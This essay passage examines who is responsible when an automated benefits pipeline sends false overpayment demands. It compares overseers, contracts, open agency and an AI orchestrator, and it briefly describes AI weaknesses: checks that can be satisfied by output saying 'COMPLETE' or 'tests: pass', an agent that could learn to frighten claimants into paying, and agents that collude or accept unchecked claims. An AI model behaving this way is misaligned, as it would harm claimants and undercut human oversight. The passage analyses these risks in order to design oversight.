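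Purposive flexibility means adjusting to circumstances to reach a goal. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child share a goal, but they lack this flexibility if they can only carry out one obvious plan in one setting. The pipeline is even less flexible, because it turns files into letters and would keep doing so even if every claimant were innocent. It also makes no statements of its own, since its letters are written on behalf of the office.

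In practice the office is not very conversable either, because its complaints department only forwards questions. A person can't excuse her ignorance by covering her ears, and the office has no excuse either, because it could start answering claimants whenever it chose.

### The view that only individuals are responsible

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to call groups morally responsible. H. D. Lewis argued in 1948 that only individuals can bear moral responsibility, and compared collective responsibility to barbarism. Manuel Velasquez has argued that a company acts only through its employees, who control their own minds and bodies, so they bear the moral responsibility for its acts. On this view, if no individual in the office is to blame for the false demand, then nobody is, and the demand is a misfortune that the office may still have to put right.

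Critics add that punishing a group tends to hurt people who did nothing wrong. The objection is particularly strong for a public office. If a court fined the benefits office $10 million, the money would come from taxpayers or from the budget for claimants, while the managers who bought the system would keep their salaries.

Pettit's main practical reply is that if only individuals could be responsible, people would have an incentive to organise themselves so that the group did harm and every member had a good excuse. The critics can partly answer this by blaming whoever set up the arrangement, but that works only if someone did so deliberately or carelessly. Offices often end up with such arrangements through a series of separate purchases, none of them unreasonable.

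This dispute matters less for the warehouse worker than it might seem, because answerability doesn't require blame. Even Lewis could accept that the office must explain the demand, withdraw it and compensate her. The dispute matters more for whether she is right to resent the office as well as its staff, and whether an apology from the office means anything beyond the feelings of whoever signs it.

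### Suppliers who have not organised

If other software had connected the products of 30 small suppliers, with no office or integrator, there would be no group agent to hold responsible. Virginia Held considered unorganized groups like this in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970). In one of her cases, several strangers in an underground carriage watch one passenger beat another to death, although together they could easily have stopped him. Held thought the strangers could be responsible for failing to act together, because any reasonable person could see what to do.

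Another of her cases is closer to a supply chain. Three pedestrians find a man trapped in a collapsed building. They can free him only by working together, but they disagree about how to do it, and he dies while they argue. Any of their plans would have saved him, but none was obvious enough for them to be responsible for not following it. Held argued that they could still be responsible for failing to organise themselves into a group that could choose a plan.

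Whether this applies to the 30 suppliers depends on what they know. Held's pedestrians can see the trapped man, whereas a supplier who has never heard of the false demands has no reason to organise anything. In the original office, once complaints reach the complaints department, the integrator and the estimator's vendor, each of the three knows that something is wrong and whom to call. If they keep forwarding the complaints for six months, they begin to resemble the pedestrians.

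Held's conclusion is awkward because it makes an unorganised collection responsible although the collection can't deliberate or decide anything. Stephanie Collins avoids this in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013). She argues that only agents can have duties to act, so the strangers as a collection have none. Instead, each stranger has her own duty to take steps towards forming a collective that could do what is needed. Once formed, the collective acquires the duty to act. Roughly, an individual has a duty to take these steps when the matter is morally pressing, the steps have a good enough chance of producing a collective that will act, and they don't demand too much of her.

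Collins's account is easier to use against a supplier, because one can ask what steps that supplier took. It might have passed the complaints to the others, offered to join a test or proposed someone to run it. Each of these takes little effort, even for a firm of three people. The supplier can't excuse itself by saying it couldn't have fixed the system alone, since fixing it alone was never its duty.

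A supplier's best remaining excuse for not proposing a joint test is that nobody would have replied. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's fishermen have a similar excuse, since holding back achieves little when everyone else overfishes. But a supplier can make a conditional offer, such as spending two days on a joint test if at least ten others do the same, and it risks almost nothing if they refuse. A supplier that makes this offer and hears nothing has done its part. If all 30 suppliers made the offer and the test still did not happen, perhaps because nobody could say which products ran together, there would again be a responsibility void.

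Conversations between neighbours in the chain are a useful first step but would not be enough for 30 suppliers, who form 435 pairs. A harmful combination may also involve three or four products whose makers never deal with each other directly. The suppliers would need a meeting, an agenda and a way to make decisions. If they took majority votes on whether the products were safe, whether the data was suitable and whether the system should therefore run, they could face the discursive dilemma themselves.

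### Group agents and AI systems

Christian List compared group agents with AI systems in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Both can be nonhuman agents that pursue goals and affect people's lives, and both can do harm for which no human is fully responsible. He argued that people who accept that corporations can be responsible should be open to the possibility that AI systems can be too, provided that these meet similar conditions. An AI system would have to make moral judgments, have access to the relevant information and control its actions accordingly. He treated consciousness as a separate question that matters more for whether people could owe an AI system something for its own sake.

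List concluded that regulators should allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if an arrangement is in place to transfer liability to someone else. The bare pipeline is not autonomous in his sense, but his second option suits it well because the office or the integrator could accept liability before the first letter goes out.

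A capable AI agent in charge of the pipeline would come closer to meeting the conditions for responsibility. It might notice that the payslip dates contradicted the estimate, hold the letter back and explain why when someone asked. The comparison with a corporation is weak in one respect, though, because the agent has no money of its own to lose. If it sent a false demand, it could apologise to the warehouse worker but could not repay her. Someone could give it a fund or insure it, but an insurer would first want to know who the policyholder was.

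## Ways of assigning an owner, with and without an integrating AI agent

The policyholder would have to be whoever owns the pipeline's result. People expect three different things of an owner, and one person need not do all of them:

- Answer for the result, by explaining the warehouse worker's demand, withdrawing it and paying for the harm it did.
- Change the result, by holding the letter or making the office ask for payslips before it demands money.
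- Weigh the trade-offs within the result, by deciding how many false demands the recovered money can justify.

Different parties can pay for errors, change the system and weigh its trade-offs, but only the weighing is the work of an integrating agent. An insurer can pay for a false demand without having any say in how the office runs. An engineer at the integrator can change the orchestrator in an afternoon and owe the claimants nothing. A consultant can weigh the trade-offs for a fee and have no further involvement with the office.

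### Authority and capacity

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) propose in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that a person or body owns a decision only if they have both authority over it and the capacity to understand it. Authority is the formal right to trigger a decision that binds people or is hard to undo. Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what went into the decision, how the system processed it and how the decision could be wrong. If a decision goes ahead and nobody has both, there is a responsibility vacuum. This differs from a responsibility void, because someone may still be to blame for setting things up that way.

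Romanchuk and Bondar consider software companies where AI agents write code and a person approves each change. They compare G, the rate at which decisions arrive, with H, the rate at which a reviewer can properly understand them. When G is no greater than H, an approval means that someone has examined the change. When G is far greater, the reviewer still approves changes but relies on signals such as a message that the automated tests have passed, and the approval is recorded in the same way.

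The clerk's G is 200 letters a day. Her H is zero because her screen shows neither the wage records nor the calculation, and it would still be zero if she had all day for one letter. If the office gave her the full file and she needed an hour to work out each debt by hand, she could check about eight letters a day, and checking all 200 would take 25 clerks. If she only compared the dates of payslips with the dates of benefit payments, each letter might take five minutes, and three clerks could do this for all 200.

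Romanchuk and Bondar think more automated checks would not necessarily help. Each extra "passed" message gives a hurried reviewer another reason not to open the file, and eventually nobody expects her to open it.

This argument rests on a model and includes no measurements. Romanchuk and Bondar say that it needs none, because for any fixed H there is some G large enough to overwhelm it, which is true almost by definition. But they also claim that review collapses beyond a threshold instead of getting gradually worse, and that extra checks reduce understanding. These are claims about how people behave, and they need measurements. A clerk with the file and two minutes for each letter might still catch the most obvious mistakes.

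Romanchuk and Bondar say an organisation has three options. It can slow down until people can keep up, make someone responsible for whole batches or the whole system, or let the machine decide and accept liability for whatever it does. Slowing to eight letters a day would more or less end the office's scheme.

Ownership of a whole batch is more promising, because the owner needs to know how often letters are wrong and whether the system should keep running, but not whether each letter is right. If one letter in ten is false, a random sample of 20 will contain at least one false letter about 88 per cent of the time. Checking the sample by hand takes one caseworker two and a half days. Sampling is much worse at catching rare errors. If one letter in a hundred is false, a sample of the same size will contain no false letters about four times in five.

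The owner of a batch also has to accept some overall risk, as Romanchuk and Bondar point out. In the office that risk falls on the claimants, so they would need a quick way to get a false demand withdrawn.

The office could choose among five designs. At their best, they would work as follows:

| Design | Who knows | Who can intervene | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named overseer | The overseer, from samples | The overseer, if she can stop the letters | The office |
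| Responsibility for every party | Each party, about its own part | Each party, in its own part | All the parties |
| Contracts and tests of the whole | Whoever runs the tests | Whoever can refuse to launch the system | The firm in breach, or one the contract names |
| Open agency | The people who choose the plan, and the auditors | The people who choose the plan | The office |
| Integrating AI orchestrator | The orchestrator | The orchestrator, and whoever can switch it off | The orchestrator's owner |

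### A named overseer

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, accepts that even after everyone who made a mistake has received a fair share of the blame, the harm may be far greater than all the shares together. He therefore proposes making particular people responsible for the design of the organisation. After a failure, investigators separate individual mistakes from defects in the structure. The organisation then appoints overseers, who monitor the structure and make or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, it will be clear whom to blame, even if many people again contribute to the next failure.

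One of Thompson's examples is the commission that investigated the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. It deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and its report used phrases such as "failure of imagination" and "information was not shared". Thompson objects that nobody can redesign a job on that basis, because the report doesn't identify who failed to share the information. A finding of "poor communication between services" in an inquiry into the false demands would be just as unhelpful. If the inquiry instead found that the purchasing staff had the estimator's specification and never showed it to the counter staff, the office would know which job to change.

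Thompson wants new posts for the overseers, because he thinks adding the duty to existing job descriptions is not enough. He admits the irony of solving the problem of many hands by creating more hands. But the office would have good reason to create a separate post, because its recovery manager probably has a target for money recovered and would be checking her own work if she were the overseer.

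Suppose the office appoints an overseer who has a caseworker check 20 random letters a week and who can stop all letters on her own authority. She decides to stop them whenever a sample contains two or more false demands. If one letter in ten is false, she would stop the letters in the first week about 61 per cent of the time, and by the end of the third week about 94 per cent of the time. Romanchuk and Bondar mention a similar mechanism in stock markets, the circuit breakers that regulators introduced after automated trading had outpaced human supervision.

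Thompson's wording allows for an overseer who can only recommend changes, and who therefore has capacity without authority. She would fail Romanchuk and Bondar's test and, like the clerk, could become a moral crumple zone despite her better job title.

If ministers have already set a limit, such as one false demand in a thousand letters, the overseer has little to weigh. She only compares the results with the limit, although she would need far larger samples to enforce one that strict. If nobody has set a limit, she has to choose one, which makes her the integrating agent even if she looks at only 20 letters a week.

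However, her authority doesn't extend beyond the office. She can't make the matcher's vendor explain its product unless a contract gives her that right, and the vendors have no more reason than before to think about claimants.

### Responsibility for every party

The vendors would have a reason under the proposal in Floridi's *Faultless responsibility* (2016), which concerns harm caused by actions that are each morally neutral. Floridi thinks ethics has trouble with such harm because it concentrates on intentions, which don't combine as causes do. Two people's actions can together cause something that neither of them meant. The matcher's vendor meant to return a yearly income and the estimator's vendor meant to divide it by 26, but neither meant to bill a woman who owed nothing.

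Floridi proposes starting from the person affected. To show that this is possible, he describes a simple machine, like the one that runs a vending machine, with three possible inputs and four states, of which one is good, one is bad and two are neutral. An observer can tell whether an input has made things better or worse without knowing who entered it or why. Similarly, anyone can see that a $5,200 bill leaves the warehouse worker worse off, whatever the vendors intended.

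He then treats everyone and everything that caused the change as a network, and by default assigns full responsibility to every member that made a causal difference. Good reasons can override the default. Besides strict liability, the proposal draws on two technical ideas:

- Backpropagation, the procedure by which a neural network passes an error at its output back through its layers.
- Common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

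The comparison with backpropagation is loose, because backpropagation adjusts each connection in a neural network according to its effect on the error, whereas Floridi starts by assigning full responsibility to every agent.

The main attraction for the office is that the organisations would no longer benefit from ignorance. Suppose the contracts made each of the six organisations pay $100 for every false demand, whoever was at fault. If 20 of the day's 200 letters were false, each would pay $2,000 that day, and the estimator's vendor would soon ask whose incomes it was dividing. The base-model supplier, which contributed only some wording, might stop selling to the office. The supplier and the clerk would both have a good case for an override, but the other parties would ask for one too, and they could reuse their existing excuses.

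Nobody would have power over the whole system, either, and seven fully responsible parties might each wait for the others to act. Someone would also have to count the false demands before anyone could pay for them, and no party does that now. Floridi cares more about preventing harm and improving the conditions in which people live than about punishing individuals. Given that aim, his proposal works better as a reason for the parties to appoint an owner than as a replacement for one.

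### Contracts and tests of the whole

Engineers of online services have been combining strangers' components for more than twenty years, and they rely heavily on contracts. A contract here is a published technical description of what a service takes in and returns, often in a form that software can read. In *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents have no formal equivalent and instead advertise their abilities in ordinary language that is unverified and binds nobody. Beheshti and colleagues want contracts that also state which goals an agent accepts, how uncertain its results are and how a customer can withdraw its authority. Their paper is a manifesto and does not test such contracts.

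In the office, the matcher's contract could state that it returns a yearly total and doesn't show when the person earned it. The estimator's contract could state that it needs earnings spread evenly over the year. Even a fixed orchestrator could compare the two contracts and block the connection between the components, which would have protected the warehouse worker without anyone reading her file. But this works only if someone at the estimator's vendor thinks of the condition and writes it down, which nobody there had done.

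*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes that an agent should delegate a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If the result is too subjective or would take too many resources to check, the agent divides the task further until every piece is checkable. This is a good way to catch bad work by one service, but it would not have solved the office's problem and might have caused it. The office's system already divided the recovery of overpayments into four easily checked tasks, and none of them included the question about steady earnings.

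The whole system therefore needs its own tests, on cases a caseworker has already worked out by hand. Beheshti and colleagues point out that research on online services long ago established the need to measure the speed, cost and reliability of the combination as well as of its parts. They find this lesson almost entirely missing from the engineering of AI agents.

The tests also have to check the right thing. Romanchuk and Bondar observe that automated checks can confirm that a program builds and that the existing tests pass, but not that those tests are sufficient or that the program does what people wanted. In one of their two short code examples, an orchestrator treats a job as finished if the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open and the agent has confirmed this at least twice. In the other, a program accepts the phrase "tests: pass" as proof that the tests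 have passed. The integrator's original test of the whole system was not much better, since it checked only that each letter showed the estimator's figure.

Someone also has to set the pass mark. If the system handles 19 test cases correctly and sends one false demand, whoever decides whether to launch it has to weigh the recovered money against the harm to claimants. That person does this integrating once, and the pipeline can then run without an integrating agent until something changes. Every vendor update is such a change, so the office would need to repeat the tests fairly often.

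Contracts can make each vendor pay for its own breaches, but in cases like the warehouse worker's, nobody is in breach. Another clause would cover these cases by making the integrator pay for any false demand not caused by a vendor's breach. The integrator would then be the owner, and would presumably raise its price.

### Open agency

Drexler's 2023 open-agency model separates the roles that a single powerful agent would combine. Several AI models propose plans, and others criticise them. People then use the criticism to choose a plan. Specialised systems carry out the steps, each with a fixed budget and deadline, and other systems audit the results. The open-agency model doesn't limit how capable each system can be, so a very capable AI system could fill any role that people don't keep for themselves.

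Drexler restates the model in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay that summarises two years of his articles, and compares it with how institutions already handle large projects. Nobody in a space programme understands or controls all of it, yet spacecraft still reach the Moon. The comparison is fair, although the same kind of institution also lost Mars Polar Lander.

In the office, one model might propose sending demands at once on the basis of averaged income, and another might propose asking for payslips first. Suppose they estimate these results for 200 cases:

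| Plan | Money recovered | Extra staff cost | False demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand at once | $150,000 | None | 20 |
| Ask for payslips first | $140,000 | $3,000 | 1 |

Asking first would cost the office $13,000 and prevent 19 false demands, or about $684 each. The head of the office has to decide whether preventing a false demand is worth that much, and she acts as the integrating agent when she does.

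She also passes Romanchuk and Bondar's test more easily than the clerk, because she chooses a plan only a few times a year. But her understanding depends on the models' output. If no critic had flagged uneven earnings, the table might have shown no false demands under either plan. A report that the critics found no problems is the kind of signal that Romanchuk and Bondar worry about.

Drexler relies on variety to protect against this. He expects systems with different training and opposing roles to expose each other's mistakes and have little opportunity to collude. But planners and critics from one supplier might be too similar for this to work.

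Choosing between finished plans also gives people little control. Picking one of eight plans conveys no more information than answering three yes-or-no questions. If all eight plans average people's yearly income, no choice will help the warehouse worker. People have more influence when they set the goals and send plans back for revision, and Drexler's model includes both.

The model does not specify who pays. The office is the obvious candidate because its head chooses the plan on its behalf, and the same would be true if human consultants had written the plans.

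### An AI orchestrator that integrates

The office could also replace its fixed orchestrator with a capable AI agent that reads each file, sends work to the four services, weighs their answers against one another and decides whether a letter goes out.

The best argument for this design is that the agent could detect conflicts that nobody else sees, such as the one between the warehouse worker's payslips and her estimate. A caseworker who looked at both could handle only eight files a day. Tomašev and colleagues describe a central agent of this kind. It tracks all the tasks, their progress and the abilities of the agents doing them, and reassigns work when something goes wrong. It also adjusts the balance between aims such as cost, quality and privacy as results come in.

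They consider a balance optimal if no available alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Both of the office's plans can meet this standard, since one recovers more money and the other harms fewer people. To choose between them, the agent needs to know how bad a false demand is. If nobody tells it, its choices will still imply some value, but no person will have decided whether $684 was too much to pay.

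Current agents may also be poor at spotting conflicts, since those that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied accepted each other's factual claims without checking them. Tomašev and colleagues have a related worry about the "zone of indifference", management theorists' term for the range of instructions that a subordinate follows without thinking about them. An AI model generally complies with any request that its safety rules don't forbid, so a small misunderstanding can pass down a long chain of agents unchallenged. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question requests that are allowed but doubtful.

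They also acknowledge that a central agent is a single point of failure and may become a bottleneck. If the agent misunderstands the rule about earnings, it may misjudge every file, and the office would have no second opinion.

### Why the orchestrator still needs an owner

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) uses promise theory, which Burgess helped to develop, to examine who is responsible for such an agent. Promise theory describes a system as a set of independent parties, either people or programs, that can make promises only about their own behaviour. The integrator can therefore promise to test the estimator, to get a second estimate elsewhere or to pay if the result is wrong, but it can't promise that the estimator will be right.

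Burgess derives a "Downstream Principle" from this rule. Whoever receives a service is responsible for accepting it, because the receiver could have refused it or used another provider. If a language model recommends sending a letter and the orchestrator sends it, the orchestrator is responsible for acting on the recommendation, however bad it was. Whoever uses a component that can't make its own decisions, such as the estimator, is responsible for that component.

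Taken literally, the principle would make the claimant responsible, because she is the person furthest downstream, but she never accepted a service. In promise theory the demand is an imposition, an attempt to make someone else do something, and Burgess expects the orchestrating agent to clean up any harm to third parties. He calls the agent a focal point for responsibility, but he gives "ultimate responsibility" to its owner and "final responsibility" to the user who chose to rely on the whole chain. If the office owns the agent, it is both owner and user, so it is clearly responsible. If it rents the agent from another firm, his wording leaves room for dispute about which of them is responsible.

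Burgess thinks society may treat AI agents first as objects, then as minors, and eventually as responsible individuals. While an agent counted as a minor, someone would still have to act as its parent.

Responsibility can stay with the office even when most of the work goes elsewhere. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) distinguishes the interface boundary, where people make requests and software directs the work, from the accountability boundary, where the evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility are. An orchestrator can take over the interface without the accountability. A lawyer is responsible for a brief she files even if software found every citation and someone verified them all. Similarly, the office is responsible for a demand it issues, whoever calculated the sum.

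Hydari and Muzaffar expect a task to go to an outside component if its output is easy to check and the supplier can take on responsibility for it. Reading payslips meets both conditions, because a person can easily compare the entries with the originals and a contract can make the vendor pay for errors. Deciding that someone owes money meets neither, so their theory suggests that the office should buy the document reading but keep control of the decision and the evidence for it. They illustrate the theory with examples from fields such as auditing and medicine, but have not tested it on data from real firms.

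An office that hired an outside orchestrator could easily give up the evidence as well, by letting the supplier control the records of why each letter went out. The office would then have to defend the letters without the records it needed. The agent may also handle the same file differently on different days, so the records have to include what it did as well as what it decided.

Hydari and Muzaffar also warn about "rule debt". If one staff member tells the agent to go easy on seasonal workers and another tells it to ignore debts under $50, these instructions work as benefit policy, but nobody owns them, tests them or compares them with the law. After two years of such instructions, the office may be unable to explain why two similar claimants received different letters. The old fixed program was better in this respect because someone could at least read its rules.

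### What the agent can't do

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit money before they start a task and lose it if a panel rules against them. An agent has no money, so its owner would have to supply the deposit, which might run out quickly. A deposit of $50,000 would refund only nine people who had each paid a false debt of $5,200.

They also propose a "liability firebreak", a point in a chain of delegation where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. In the office, accepting liability would mean little unless the agent's owner had agreed in advance to pay. Without that agreement, the agent would have to stop and ask.

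Sanctions have the same weakness. Tomašev and colleagues rely partly on reputation, so that an agent with a poor record gets less work. That would probably worry the firm that sells the agent, but whether the agent behaves better depends on how the firm responds.

Romanchuk and Bondar don't accept the agent as the owner. They think giving the decision to the machine only makes the vacuum official and moves the liability to the organisation. But their two conditions, authority and capacity, don't explain why the agent is ruled out. One could argue that it passes their test regardless of the points above, because it might meet both conditions and their definition covers any "entity". The missing condition is probably answerability, because the warehouse worker needs someone who can owe her an explanation and a refund.

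### The return of the single agent

The integrating orchestrator also has a drawback for anyone who preferred the services model for its safety. If it has access to every file, makes all the trade-offs and acts on them, it may look much like the single agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

How close it comes depends mostly on its instructions and permissions. Drexler argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that finishing an assignment on time and within budget is not an open-ended objective. An agent told to process today's 200 files, hold the doubtful ones and stop at five o'clock would still be a broad but bounded service. An agent told to recover as much money as possible, with months of memory and the freedom to choose its own suppliers, would have a reason to prefer whichever estimator found the most debt, and it might also learn that people pay when they are frightened.

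The office could reduce this danger by letting the agent hold letters but not release them, change the rules or choose suppliers. The agent would then resemble a critic in Drexler's sense, and an unnecessary hold would usually only delay a letter. Suppose it holds 30 of the day's 200 letters, including all 20 false ones. If each caseworker can check eight files a day, checking the held letters would take four caseworkers, while checking all 200 would take 25. People in the office would still decide how readily the agent holds letters, and so how to balance missed false letters against unnecessary holds.

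This arrangement needs caseworkers who can still judge a file. Tomašev and colleagues point to an old paradox of automation. When machines handle the routine cases, people see only the difficult ones and lose the practice they need to deal with them. They suggest occasionally giving people work the machine could have done. They also warn that people who receive too many approval requests start to approve them without looking. The overseer's weekly sample of 20 letters would give the caseworkers some practice on ordinary files and would also include false demands that the agent had failed to hold.
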